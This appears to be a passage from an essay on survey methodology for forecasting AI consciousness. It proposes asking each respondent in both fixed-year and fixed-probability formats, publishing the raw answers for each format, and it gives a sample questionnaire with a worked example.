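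The most promising change is to ask each person in both formats, plot their answers on one graph, and let the person resolve any conflict. The extra questions would take longer and might confuse people. Surveyors can reduce the risk of confusion by testing the questionnaire on people who think aloud as they answer, as AI Impacts already does. They should also randomise which format comes first and save the original answers before showing the graph. Each person's answers in the first format would then allow the same comparison between groups as existing surveys.

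The revisions would be informative even if nobody ever learns when AI systems become conscious. Suppose people gave a 70% probability by 2100, but also named 2100 as the date by which the probability reaches 90%. If they usually kept the 70% and moved the date, the fixed-date answer would be closer to what they believe on reflection. Their choice could also depend on which answer is easier to change on the screen, so the designers would need to make both equally easy. Making the two answers agree would make a person's forecasts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with AI forecasts.

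Finally, researchers should publish the raw answers separately for each format. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the size of the format effect for HLMI, but all its displayed results combine the two formats, so anyone who wants the details for other milestones needs the data. This remedy has the best record, because the public release of the 2023 answers let Adamczewski check the curve fitting and report the medians for each format. Summaries by others tend to omit the difference between formats. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives only the combined 2023 forecast for HLMI, and lists the effect of question wording separately, as a general limitation of surveys.

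### A model questionnaire

The following version would take a few minutes to answer. It begins with a definition and instructions: "An AI system has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that system. Consider any AI system anywhere, and allow for the possibility that a catastrophe, a ban or a lack of interest prevents people from building one."

1. How likely is it that an AI system with subjective experience exists already or will exist at some time in the future? (0% to 100%, decimals allowed)
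2. How likely is it that one exists today?
3. How likely is it that one will exist by the end of 2050, and by the end of each of these two other years? (The survey draws the other years at random.)
4. In what year will the likelihood first reach 10%, 50% and 90%? (Each part also accepts "it already has" and "it never will".)
5. This graph shows all your answers. Do any of them fail to match what you believe? If so, please change them.
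6. If you answered 50% to any question, did you mean an even chance, or that you have no idea?
7. If an AI system with subjective experience existed, how likely is it that experts could tell?
8. How likely is it that engineers will have built a system with the following features by the end of 2030, and in what year will that be 50% likely? (A published list of indicators follows, with named judges.)

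Half of the respondents would see question 4 before question 3. The survey team should also randomise the order of the two parts of question 8. Question 8 is the only one certain to have an answer that anyone can score within a few years.

Ruth would answer 85% to the first question. Suppose she then gives 80% for 2100 but, out of habit, names 2100 as her year of 90% likelihood. The graph would show that point above her 85% ceiling. She could change the year to "it never will", or she could decide that 85% was too low and raise it.
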